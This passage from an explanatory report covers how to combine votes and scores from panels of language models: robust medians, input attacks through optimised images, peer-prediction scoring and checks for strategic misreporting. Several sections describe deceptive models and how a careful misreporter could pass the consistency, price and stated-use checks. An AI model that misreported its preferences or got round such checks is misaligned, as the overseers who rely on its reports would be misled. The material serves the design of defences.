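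Discussion also removes much of the independence that makes a majority vote valuable. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a small open model answered questions separately and then exchanged their answers and reasoning. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered the same number of times without seeing one another's work. After twelve rounds, on questions where the first answers had differed, the three debating copies had 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, depending on the model, while the copies that reconsidered alone had 1.70 to 2.10.

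This loss came with little gain in accuracy. Three rounds of debate beat a majority vote on the first answers by about one percentage point for two models and by no measurable amount for a third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 points more common than in the control condition. Groups that began split 2 to 1 and ended in agreement settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reached a similar result with another small model. Across seven tests, a single agent averaged 72 per cent, one form of debate 74 per cent and a simple majority vote 77 per cent.

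An agent's written reasons for changing its answer after a discussion are weak evidence that it had good reason to change. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after they had read the others' messages but before they had written anything. In about half to two-thirds of cases, the agent already gave the new answer. The messages may still have contained good arguments, and the reasoning in them influenced readers more than the bare answers did. But similar explanations from three agents after a discussion are not three separate findings.

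Discussion is most useful when one agent knows something that the others don't. Suppose three agents are choosing a supplier and only one has read that the cheapest has closed. If they voted before talking, they would probably choose the closed supplier. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that correcting a wrong consensus contributed most to a group's accuracy, although such corrections were rare and majority pressure discouraged them. The agents could first share facts and documents, without saying which option they prefer, and then vote separately.

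Discussion can also strengthen a cycle. If the three models in the running example discuss one pair at a time and the minority always gives way, model 3 switches to A over B and model 2 switches to C over A. All three ballots then contain the cycle that only model 1 held at the start. B loses its lead in the Borda count, and C's chance of winning under the maximal lottery rises from one in five to one in three.

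A designer who wants the benefits of discussion can collect secret ballots before and after it. If the winner changes, someone can check whether a new fact or argument explains the change or whether the models just moved towards the majority. If a vote of 5 to 4 becomes 9 to 0 without any new information, the second result is no stronger than the first. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse models' preferences, and that these effects do not grow steadily with group size. A discussion that works well with three agents may therefore distort the preferences of thirty, so the designer should compare the two sets of ballots again whenever the group changes size.

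## Combining scores when a minority of models is corrupted

A model's report can also be useless or distorted even when the model isn't acting strategically. Its reply may be in the wrong format for the counting program, or someone may have shown it an image designed to change its answers. If only a minority of the panel fails in this way, a designer can limit the damage by taking a kind of median of the scores instead of their average. A median protects well against extreme scores but poorly against small, plausible changes, and it can discard the sincere views of a minority.

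### How reports become corrupted

Judges usually return their scores as structured text, which a program called a parser turns into numbers. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes several ways this goes wrong. If the text is malformed or the model refuses to answer, the parser often records zero for every quality being scored. Some judges give nearly everything top marks. Others score one quality sensibly and another absurdly. Sometimes the parser returns a number outside the scale. Across the study's 13 judges, parsing failed on average 0.6 per cent of the time on one set of answers and 3.4 per cent on another. For the smallest judge, Gemma 4B, it failed 33 per cent of the time on the second set.

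The easiest fix for a failed parse is to record the score as missing instead of zero. Refusals need more care because they can depend on the model's preferences. When a model gives only top scores, the problem is even harder to fix because each score looks like a valid opinion.

People can also corrupt a model's report by choosing what the model sees. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues left the models unchanged and optimised their inputs. They used reinforcement learning to write text that a model would prefer to almost anything else, and adjusted the pixels of 256×256 images for the same purpose. They also optimised "soft prompts", strings of numbers that take the place of words.

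The optimisation used only forced choices between two options, but other responses changed too. Models gave higher ratings when asked how happy an experience had made them, and the tone of their free-form replies became more positive. The ratings used a scale from 1 to 7, according to Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?* *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, reports that they rose from 5.3 to 6.5. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, adds that models shown the images did about as well as before on standard capability tests. A designer who checked only a judge's accuracy could therefore miss the change.

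Williams argues that such measures do not separate pleasure from preference or role-play. Whoever chooses the image can shift the answers whichever of these they reflect, so the designer of a panel doesn't need to settle that question. According to the walk-through, an image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another. An attacker would then need a separate image for each model in a mixed panel, but a single image could affect every copy of the same model.

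### Contamination and the breakdown point

Suppose five models score a plan from 0 to 10 and report 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. If the parser fails on one of the 8s and records 0, the mean falls from 7.6 to 6.0, while the median falls from 8 to 7.

| Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 0, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6.0 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 7, 7, 8 | 4.4 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 0, 7, 7 | 2.8 | 0 |

This difference can change which plan wins. If a rival plan has scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7, its mean is 6.2 and its median is 6. After one failed parse, the rival wins on the mean, but the first plan still wins on the median.

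Statisticians call this kind of failure contamination. In the standard version, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each judge's score is usually centred on the true score, but with probability α it comes from another source that can produce any value. Adding judges does not remove the resulting bias from the mean. If the true score is 3 and every judge has a 10 per cent chance of a failure recorded as 0, the expected mean is 2.7 whether the panel has three judges or 300.

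The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of the scores that someone must replace to move the result as far as they like. With five scores, it is one in five for the mean, because a single extreme score can move the mean any distance, and three in five for the median. The median stays within the range of the good scores as long as fewer than half of all the scores are corrupted. No method can protect against every corrupted majority, because the corrupted scores can look like a genuine consensus.

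A fixed scale limits the harm a corrupted judge can do. If the parser rejects numbers outside 0 to 10, one corrupted judge in five can move the mean by at most 2 points.

### From PoLL to RoPoLL

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed the panel that Acharya and colleagues set out to improve. The panel, called PoLL ("panel of LLM evaluators"), consisted of three small models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model scored an answer separately. PoLL combined right-or-wrong judgments by majority vote. It averaged scores on a 1-to-5 scale, because three judges often had no majority for any one score.

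On three sets of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human raters was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 alone scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 and cost seven to eight times as much. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its first score to 0.73, so part of its deficit came from the prompt. Individual judges also tended to overrate their own answers, and the panel reduced this bias.

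PoLL's majority vote is already a median, of scores that are all 0 or 1, so a corrupted minority can change its result only when the good judges disagree. Its mean has no such protection. RoPoLL ("robust PoLL") keeps the panel and replaces the mean with a geometric median. This extends the ordinary median to judges who score several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. Each judge's scores then form a point in space, and the geometric median is the point *z* with the smallest total distance to the judges' points *y*ᵢ:

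minimise Σ ‖*z* − *y*ᵢ‖.

No simple formula gives this point, so RoPoLL approaches it in steps:

1. Start from the mean of the judges' points.
2. Measure the distance from the current estimate to each judge.
3. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by that distance, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.
4. Take the weighted average as the new estimate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimate stops moving.

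For example, suppose two judges score an answer (4, 3) and (3, 4) for helpfulness and correctness, and a third judge's reply fails to parse and counts as (0, 0). The mean is (2.33, 2.33). The failed reply is furthest from this mean, so its share of the weight drops from 33 to 21 per cent, and the next estimate is (2.75, 2.75). After further steps the estimate settles at (3.21, 3.21), with the failed reply holding only 8 per cent of the weight. The mean of the other two judges' scores is (3.5, 3.5), and the median of each quality across all three replies is (3, 3).

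If the faulty scores were (−100, −100) instead, the geometric median would still be (3.21, 3.21), but the mean would be (−31, −31). A distant point affects the geometric median only through its direction, but it shifts the mean more the farther away it is.

Acharya and colleagues use a known result to limit the error. Suppose at least a share 1 − α of the judges are within a distance *r* of the true scores, where α is below one half. Then the geometric median is within

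*r*(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of the true scores, wherever the other judges are. With a fifth of the judges corrupted, the limit is 1.03 times *r*. With two-fifths it is 1.34 times *r*, and with 49 per cent it is 3.6 times *r*. The limit does not shrink as the panel grows, because it depends on how far the good judges themselves stray. The researchers also calculate how likely it is that enough judges are close to the truth, but for three judges with correlated errors that calculation guarantees nothing.

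### Tests on 13 judges

The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks, using panels of three models drawn from 13 open models of 4 to 675 billion parameters. In HelpSteer 2, trained people rate answers on five qualities from 0 to 4. HelpSteer 3 records which of two answers people prefer, and the researchers reduced each comparison to a single score. UltraFeedback scores answers on four qualities, but its reference scores come from GPT-4, so accuracy there means agreement with another model.

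They then replaced randomly chosen scores with bad ones, at rates of up to 50 per cent, and compared the root mean square error of the two methods.

| Replacement scores | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| None | Error higher by up to 6.4%, typically 0.9% |
| The reference score plus random noise | Slightly worse |
| All zeros, or the reference scores inverted | Errors within 0.3 points of each other |
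| Lowest or highest mark at random for each quality | 1.18 against 1.45 (HelpSteer 2, 30% replaced) |
| Numbers far off the scale | About 9.2 against 4,951 (HelpSteer 2, 40% replaced) |

The last row shows the largest advantage but matters least in practice, because scores with an error of 9.2 are useless on a scale from 0 to 4, and a parser that rejected impossible numbers would prevent both errors. The fourth row is more informative. Acharya and colleagues stress that this small panel beat a single model with 675 billion parameters, whose error was 1.55 with the same share of its scores replaced. The mean of the panel's scores also beat that model, so some of the gain came from using three judges instead of one.

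Averaging does best when errors are random and unbiased, because they cancel out. It can also beat the geometric median when judges often fail and report 0. If two of three judges report 0, the geometric median is 0, while the mean is a third of the remaining judge's score. Suppose the true score is 3 and each of the three judges is exactly right unless it fails. If each fails independently 30 per cent of the time, the root-mean-square error is 1.39 for the geometric median and 1.20 for the mean. At 10 per cent, it is 0.50 for the geometric median and 0.60 for the mean. The two methods have equal error when the failure rate is one in six.

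Most judges in the study produced output that failed to parse far less often than that, which favours the geometric median. But zeros from failed parsing are also the errors that a designer can most easily remove before combining the scores. All the corruption in the main tests was artificial, and the researchers say the most important next step is a large test on natural failures. Until then, the case for RoPoLL is mostly that its drawbacks are small. It takes microseconds to compute, and its error on clean scores was at most 6.4 per cent higher.

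### How many reversed ballots a majority survives

Pairwise ballots limit each model's influence automatically, because no ballot can count for more than one vote on a pair. If corruption reverses one model's choice between A and B, A loses a vote and B gains one, so the margin changes by 2. A majority with margin *m* therefore survives any *k* reversals only if

*m* > 2*k*.

If *m* equals 2*k*, the result can be a tie. In a panel of nine, a 5 to 4 majority survives no reversals, a 6 to 3 majority survives one, and a unanimous vote survives four. The calculation is the same whether a model misreports deliberately or a program garbles its ballot. Losing a ballot changes the margin by only 1, so a majority survives *k* lost ballots if *m* is greater than *k*. This is another reason to treat a failed parse as an abstention instead of guessing the answer.

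In the running example, model 1 has cyclic preferences, model 2 ranks the options A, B, C, and model 3 ranks them B, C, A. The majorities for A over B and C over A have margins of only 1, so only the unanimous majority for B over C survives one reversal. Reversing a model's whole ballot always breaks the majority cycle:

| Ballot reversed | A or B | B or C | C or A | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
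| Model 1 | B, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | A, 2 to 1 | B |
| Model 2 | B, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 3 to 0 | B |
| Model 3 | A, 3 to 0 | B, 2 to 1 | A, 2 to 1 | A |

The corrupted votes look more decisive than the honest vote, which had no Condorcet winner, so a clear result is not evidence that the ballots are uncorrupted.

No single corrupted ballot can make C the Condorcet winner, because B beats C by a margin of 3. Under the Borda count, however, C wins if model 2's ballot is corrupted to C, A, B, with 4 points to B's 3 and A's 2. A designer who worries about corruption can rerun the chosen rule for every possible change to a single ballot and see whether the winner changes. This is quick for a small panel.

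### Shared failures, small shifts and sincere outliers

Even if each model has a low failure rate, corrupted models can be in the majority on some items. If three judges each fail 30 per cent of the time, independently, at least two of them fail on 22 per cent of items. With five independent judges that each fail 10 per cent of the time, a majority fails on only 0.9 per cent of items. But if all those failures come from a parser the five judges share, they fail together on 10 per cent of items. Adding judges that use the same parser would not help, though giving the judges different parsers might.

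A median also gives little protection against a small change near the middle. If one of the scores 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 drops from 8 to 7, the median falls by a whole point and the mean by only 0.2. The changed score doesn't look suspicious, since two other models also gave a 7. Optimised images may have this kind of effect, since a rise from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale could change a close decision but still looks like an ordinary opinion.

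Conversely, an unusual score may come from an uncorrupted model. On UltraFeedback, Acharya and colleagues found that Claude models ranked answers well but scored them lower than the reference on all four qualities, by 0.5 to 0.8 points for truthfulness. Some smaller models scored too high by similar amounts. If a panel had one low-scoring model and two high-scoring ones, the geometric median would give the low-scoring model less weight, even if it ranked the answers best. Pairwise ballots avoid this problem because a model that scores every answer one point lower still picks the same answer from each pair.

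Pairwise ballots do not help when the minority disagrees about which option is better, even if the minority is right because it knows something the others don't. Robust methods assume that there is one true score and that scores far from the rest are mistakes. This assumption fails completely when the scores represent interests. Suppose five models rate a plan 8, 8, 8, 1 and 1, and the two low scores come from models whose work the plan would end. The median is 8, the same as if those two had not objected. The mean, 5.2, reflects their opposition, but a designer who prefers the median can publish the individual scores beside it.

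## Rewarding and checking honest reports

A designer can also try to reward models for reporting honestly. This is easy if someone will eventually learn the right answer, because the designer can then reward the models that gave it. Peer prediction is meant for cases where nobody will learn the answer. It scores each model's report by how well that report helps to predict the other models' reports. It works best when all the models report on the same fact. Its guarantees are much weaker for preferences, and a designer has to compare what a model says with what the same model says and does elsewhere.

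### How a score can make honesty pay

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) developed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for people who review products, but their numerical example also applies to two models reviewing a plan. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each model inspects it separately and forms an opinion, "good" or "bad". A sound plan looks good to a model 85 per cent of the time, and a flawed plan 45 per cent of the time.

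Paying the models for agreement would not make them honest. If model 1 thinks the plan is bad, there is still a 54 per cent chance that model 2 thinks it is good, so model 1 is more likely to match model 2 by saying "good". Peer prediction scores model 1 differently:

1. Model 1 reports its opinion.
2. The scorer uses that report to work out how likely model 2 is to say "good". This is 71 per cent if model 1 said "good" and 54 per cent if it said "bad".
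3. Model 2 reports. Model 1's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the scorer had given to model 2's actual report.

| Model 1 reports | Score if model 2 reports "good" | Score if model 2 reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| "bad" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

If model 1 thinks the plan is bad and model 2 is honest, model 1 can expect these scores:

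- honest report: 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78) = −0.69
- false report: 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) = −0.75

Model 1 also does better by reporting honestly when it thinks the plan is good, with an expected score of −0.60 rather than −0.67. The expected logarithm is highest when the scorer uses model 1's own probabilities, and only an honest report leads the scorer to use them.

This argument assumes that the scorer knows the figures of 85 and 45 per cent, that both models share those beliefs, that model 2 is honest, and that model 1 cares only about its score. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, point out that the last assumption excludes, for example, a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers. It also excludes a model that wants a particular plan to win a vote. In the example, lying lowers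 the model's score by only 0.06 points. The designer can raise this loss to 6 points by multiplying all the scores by 100, but the model still gains by lying if changing the result of the vote is worth more than 6 points to it.

### When every model gives the same answer

If both models always say "good" without looking at the plan, each scores −0.34 every time, while honest models average −0.63. Neither has a reason to stop, since saying "bad" while the other says "good" would score −0.62. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports have nothing to do with the plan. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof that with two participants, one question and two possible answers, every scheme of this kind that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that gives higher scores than honesty.

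Asking several similar questions helps to reward honest reports more than automatic agreement. In a method that Shnayder and colleagues extend, a model gains a point if it agrees with the other model about the same plan. It loses a point if its answer about a second plan matches the other model's answer about a third. In the example, honest models agree about the same plan 62.5 per cent of the time and match on different plans 54.5 per cent of the time, so they average 0.08 points. Models that always say "good" match every time in both cases, so they average zero.

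If two models both report "good" when their honest answer is "bad", and "bad" when it is "good", they also average 0.08. No score based only on the models' agreement can distinguish this swap from honest reporting, but a few questions with known answers would reveal it.

### Scoring free-form answers

Most answers from language models are longer than one word. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, handle this with a separate language model, which they call the expert. The expert estimates how probable model *t*'s answer is, with and without first reading model *s*'s answer. Model *s* then scores

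log P(answer of *t* | answer of *s*) − log P(answer of *t*),

added up over all the other models and experts. An answer scores well if reading it makes the other answers easier to predict. The researchers expect informed answers to do this best, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but not the other way round.

The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, including one that had been told to deceive. The expert was SmolLM 135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The researchers also trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on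 the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model did.

In a second set of tests, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. Small experts often did better than large ones. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy of Qwen2.5 3B scored higher on 80 per cent of questions. When Qwen2.5 3B was the expert and the participants were copies of Qwen2.5 7B, the honest copy scored higher on only 44 per cent, worse than chance. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can't solve a question relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and gets a lower score. Judges that rated the answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

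The scores are less reliable outside science and mathematics. Across topics in mathematics, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For single answers, the correlation between score and correctness was never above 0.2, and with a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16. The scores are therefore better for comparing models over many questions than for checking one answer.

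The method can also reward deception. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but the deceptive models scored higher when there were two or three. With a much smaller expert, the honest models usually still scored higher against two deceptive ones, but results were mixed against three. The researchers prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, if all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs. They also prove that honesty is close to an equilibrium when those beliefs differ, as long as the differences are limited and there are enough participants and experts. Neither proof covers models that collude.

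### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, reward judges instead of the models that write the answers. One model answers questions, and three judges with 7 billion parameters each say whether an answer is correct. For any two judges, let *a* be the number of answers that both call correct, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one or only the other calls correct, and *d* the number that neither does. The method calculates

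*ad* − *bc*

for each half of a batch of answers and multiplies the two results. A judge's payment is the sum of these products over the other judges.

Suppose two judges review eight answers, split into two halves of four. In each half, both judges accept the same two answers and reject the other two. Each half then gives 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, so the product is 16. If one judge instead accepts everything, each half gives 2 × 0 − 2 × 0 = 0, and the product is zero. If one judge reverses all its verdicts, each half gives −4 and the product is again 16, so here too reversed verdicts earn the same reward as honest ones.

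This payment comes from *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). Under its assumptions, no other strategy pays a participant more than honesty, whatever the others do. This guarantee is stronger than that of an honest equilibrium, where honesty is only guaranteed to be a participant's best strategy if the others are honest too. The participants may still all earn more under some other combination of strategies.

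Chen and colleagues start from the probabilities that each judge gives to "correct" and "incorrect". Over ten rounds, they shift these probabilities in whatever direction raises the reward, without retraining the judges. The judges then decide by majority vote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four sets of exam-style questions.

| Questions | Best of four simpler methods | Best judge alone | Peer Elicitation Games |
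|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

The largest gains over the simpler methods are 9.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 10.8 on MMLU. Compared with the best judge alone, they are 4.1 and 8.0 points. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the final accuracy is still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

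The proof of honesty assumes that the questions are of a similar kind, that each judge treats them all the same way, and that the judges' errors are independent. Chen and colleagues argue that the errors are independent because the judges run separately, but Kohli's nine judges also ran separately and still made many of the same mistakes. When judges share a mistake, the payment rewards it as if it were knowledge. Chen and colleagues also note that their method is limited to factual questions.

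### Weighting votes by patterns of agreement

Patterns of agreement can also help after the models have voted, without rewarding anyone. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose two ways to use them. Their Optimal Weight rule multiplies each model's vote by

*w* = ln((*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)),

where *x* is the model's accuracy and *K* the number of possible answers. With two answers, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time has 0.85. The stronger model therefore outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. Ai and colleagues prove that no rule is more accurate on average if the models' errors are independent.

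The designer usually doesn't know how accurate each model is, so the researchers estimate accuracy from how often the models agree. Independent models that are usually right agree often, while a model that guesses agrees with the others only by chance.

Their other rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, uses the agreement rates directly. It compares the votes for each option with the number expected if the other models had answered differently:

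advantage of *s* = votes for *s* − Σ (average chance that model *i* picks *s*, had another model *j* answered differently), summed over every model *i*.

Ai and colleagues give an example with two answers, A and B, and four models. Models P and Q are always right, while R and S guess. On one question P and Q say A, while R and S say B, so a majority vote ties. P and Q always agree with each other, and every other pair agrees half the time. If Q had said B, P would have said B too, so the chance of P saying A is 0 judging by Q, and 1/2 judging by R or S. The average is 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for Q and 1/2 each for R and S, so the expected number of votes for A is 5/3. A wins because its 2 votes are more than expected, while B's 2 votes are fewer than the expected 7/3.

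However, the rule does not account for why P and Q agree. If they were copies that made the same random guess every time, the agreement rates would be the same as before, and the rule would still favor them.

The researchers tested both rules on UltraFeedback, where the models choose the better of two chatbot answers, on MMLU, and on data from ARMMAN, a health organisation that wants to predict which mothers will drop out of a phone programme. With the stronger model from each of four families, the percentages correct were:

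| | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

These gains over majority voting are small but consistent. In 16 combinations of models on each dataset, Optimal Weight with accuracies fitted to the agreement rates beat majority voting about 98 per cent of the time, by at most 14 points. All three methods did poorly on MMLU questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong answer. Majority voting was right on 17 per cent of these questions, Inverse Surprising Popularity on 19 per cent and Optimal Weight on 25 per cent. This fits Kohli's finding that weighting recovers little of what a panel loses through shared mistakes.

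### What a score means to a model not trained on it

Peer prediction is supposed to motivate the models, which Optimal Weight does not need to do. A score can change a model's behaviour only if someone trains the model on it, or if the model has information about the score and acts to raise it. Mentioning the score in a prompt therefore encourages honesty only if the model acts to raise it, and a designer would have to test whether it does.

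For a model that wasn't trained on the score, the score is only a measurement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory alone gives reason to expect the score to work only for models trained on it, but their experiments suggest that it can be useful for others too. Larger Llama models, which had never trained on the score, got higher scores than smaller ones. Small experts also detected a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. A designer who uses the score this way relies on those experiments, which mostly concern factual questions, and not on the proof that honesty is rewarded.

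### Why private tastes are harder to reward

Suppose two models say which of two jokes they prefer, and each independently prefers joke X with a probability of 65 per cent. Model 1's preference carries no information about model 2's, so the scorer predicts a 65 per cent chance that model 2 will report X, whatever model 1 reports. Honest and false reports therefore receive the same expected score. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, notes that in such cases always giving the same answer does at least as well as honesty. A model with even a slight interest in the result of the vote would then have a reason to lie.

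Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed a method for subjective questions that does not favour the majority. Participants give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, so Y scores well if 30 per cent choose it when the group expected 20 per cent. People in a minority can therefore score well by answering honestly. But the method requires each person's taste to be informative about other people's, so that those who prefer Y expect it to be more popular than the others do.

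*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts peer prediction to pairwise preferences. A participant who compares A with B receives a payment that depends on how one other participant compares A with a third option, C, and how another compares B with C. The payment is −2 if the three answers form a cycle, 2 if the others' answers put C between A and B in the order the participant reported, and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone's answers follow the same probabilities and those probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that Chawla and colleagues found language models often violate.

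The running example shows one result of these assumptions failing. Model 2 ranks the options A, B, C. The other two models both choose B over C and C over A. Model 2 loses 2 points if it honestly reports A over B, because that completes a cycle, and gains 2 if it lies and reports B over A. So it loses points for disagreeing with the others, even though its own ranking is consistent.

*Carrot and Stick* also tested the method on the sushi rankings of 249 people of similar age and background. More than 75 per cent of them earned a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about half when everyone answered at random. The researchers deliberately chose people who were similar, and they warn that polarised tastes can make misreporting profitable. For example, buyers who want the newest phone may rank phone features in nearly the opposite order from buyers who want a cheap and reliable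 one.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler scheme, in which a participant gains a point for every pair of options that they and another participant rank in the same order, and loses one for every pair they rank differently. Honest reports score best if there is a true order and each participant's opinion is more likely to match it than to reverse it. All the participants could still score well by submitting the same fixed ranking, such as the order in which the options appear. Shuffling and relabelling the options for each participant prevents this, but participants could still coordinate on something visible in the options themselves. For example, reviewers could rank papers by their authors' universities, and language models could rank answers by length.

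De Marzo and colleagues found that models often share tastes, so one model's preference may help to predict another's. But shared training can produce the same pattern. If several developers train their models to say that they don't mind being shut down, each model's statement predicts the others' very well, so the statements would score highly whether or not they were true. If a designer used such scores to weight ballots, a model that honestly reported an unusual preference would lose influence.

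### Asking the same question in other forms

A designer can check a model's private preference by comparing its answers with one another. Swapping the order of the options identifies models that favour a position. On the ARMMAN data, Ai and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 chose the option labelled A 76 per cent of the time and a small Qwen model 21 per cent, while the four stronger models chose it between 49 and 56 per cent of the time. Asking the model which option it would rather avoid, or to rank several options, can also reveal answers that it gives carelessly or makes up on the spot. Inconsistent answers do not prove that a model is lying, however, because the format of a question can change its answers even when it has no motive to mislead.

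A careful misreporter can easily pass these checks. If model 2's true ranking is A, B, C, it can choose the false ranking A, C, B and answer every question accordingly. Model 1, which honestly reports a cycle, would fail any test that requires a consistent ranking. A designer who drops inconsistent ballots could therefore remove the honest model and keep the dishonest one. Asking the questions in separate conversations makes a false ranking harder to maintain, but the model may still work out the same advantageous false ranking each time.

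### Comparing statements with costly choices

If a model says that it strongly prefers plan B to plan A, the designer can offer it either B alone or A plus 5 points. If the model takes A and the points, that suggests its stated preference was false or exaggerated. This check detects preferences that a model states only because stating them has no consequences.

This method works only if the points matter to the model, and it was unclear whether the coins in Tagliabue and Dung's experiment did. The designer could instead use something the model already works towards, such as computing time for its task. A model may still decline to give any up because its preference is real but mild.

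A model that gains enough from a false ballot will give up points to make it believable. If the false ballot is worth 20 points to the model, giving up 5 still leaves it ahead. Requiring 25 points would expose it, but many honest models would also refuse to give up that much. Requiring models to give up points therefore works best for catching lies that are worth little to the liar.

### Changing the stated use of the answer

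A designer can also ask a model the same question both when the answer will count towards a decision and when it will not, telling the model which case applies before it answers. To keep these statements true, the designer can choose at random which comparisons count. A model that reports B over C when the answer counts, but C over B when it doesn't, is responding to how its answer will be used as well as to the options.

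Some answers need to have no effect at all. Telling the model that its answer has only a 10 per cent chance of counting would not remove the motive to lie, because if lying carries no penalty, any chance of influencing the outcome is reason enough to lie. Even a clear difference between answers that count and answers that don't does not establish which are honest. The model may think harder when its answer matters, or tailor its answer to please the researcher when it doesn't.

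This check misses a model that doesn't believe what it is told about how its answers will be used, or one that lies every time so that its record looks consistent in later votes. It also misses answers a developer has trained into the model, since these may stay the same however the model is told they will be used.

A model could pass all three checks by acting on the same false ranking for every question, price and stated use. As far as the tests could show, it would then have that ranking in the behavioural sense of "preference". The difference between this ranking and its true one would matter only in a situation the tests did not cover, such as a vote with higher stakes than any price the designer had offered.

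## Panels of models and the people who oversee them

No check can guarantee that a model's ballot is honest, so people have to decide how much power to give a panel's verdict. Under one recent proposal, the panel would only publish advice. Other designs let models decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people.

### A panel to review safety tests

A public health physician with more than 20 years' experience of research on human subjects proposed an advisory panel. The physician notes that in safety tests, researchers routinely do things to AI models that would require consent or ethical review if the subject were a person or an animal. Models may be moral patients, which *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) defines as entities that matter morally for their own sake. Even if they are, asking for their consent would not work, because many tests depend on deceiving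 the model and developers train models to comply with requests.

Researchers who study people face a similar problem when subjects cannot consent, for example because they will be unconscious when an emergency treatment begins. They can then consult representatives of the affected community. The physician wants to do the same for models, which, unlike laboratory animals, can take part in a consultation. Models from different lineages would follow a published protocol to discuss a planned test from the subject's point of view. A public registry would hold their opinions, dissents, suggested changes and full transcripts. Labs would take part voluntarily and could ignore the advice.

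The analogy is weakest on representation. People from the same community usually share some of the subjects' interests, but nobody knows whether a GPT model shares any with Claude. Emergency medicine also has, in addition to the consultation, a review board that can forbid the study, and the panel would have no such board.

Researchers who want results from potentially distressing experiments on models now also set the limits on those experiments. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports experiments that altered models' internal activity to study how models represent pain. The researchers committed to using the lowest intensity that had a measurable effect, where possible, and as few test items as the statistics allowed. They chose not to explain the experiment to the models afterwards, because that would have exposed new copies to the same potentially harmful material. Tagliabue and Dung subjected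 Claude models to harsh criticism. They found no established standard for how much was tolerable, so they used pilot tests to choose a level.

The physician plans a pilot with several rounds, success criteria fixed in advance and a calibration round on synthetic material. If the organiser plants known problems in that material, they can easily count how many the panel misses. The pilot would also compare the panel with human ethicists and with the strongest single models. The comparison with single models matters because a panel may be no better than its best member, as in Kohli's study. The comparison with ethicists will be harder to interpret, because a disagreement could mean that the panel made a mistake or that it detected something about models that the ethicists overlooked.

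All this is still a proposal. The physician was applying for funding through Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 24 July 2026 and lists no awards. No results from the pilot have appeared.

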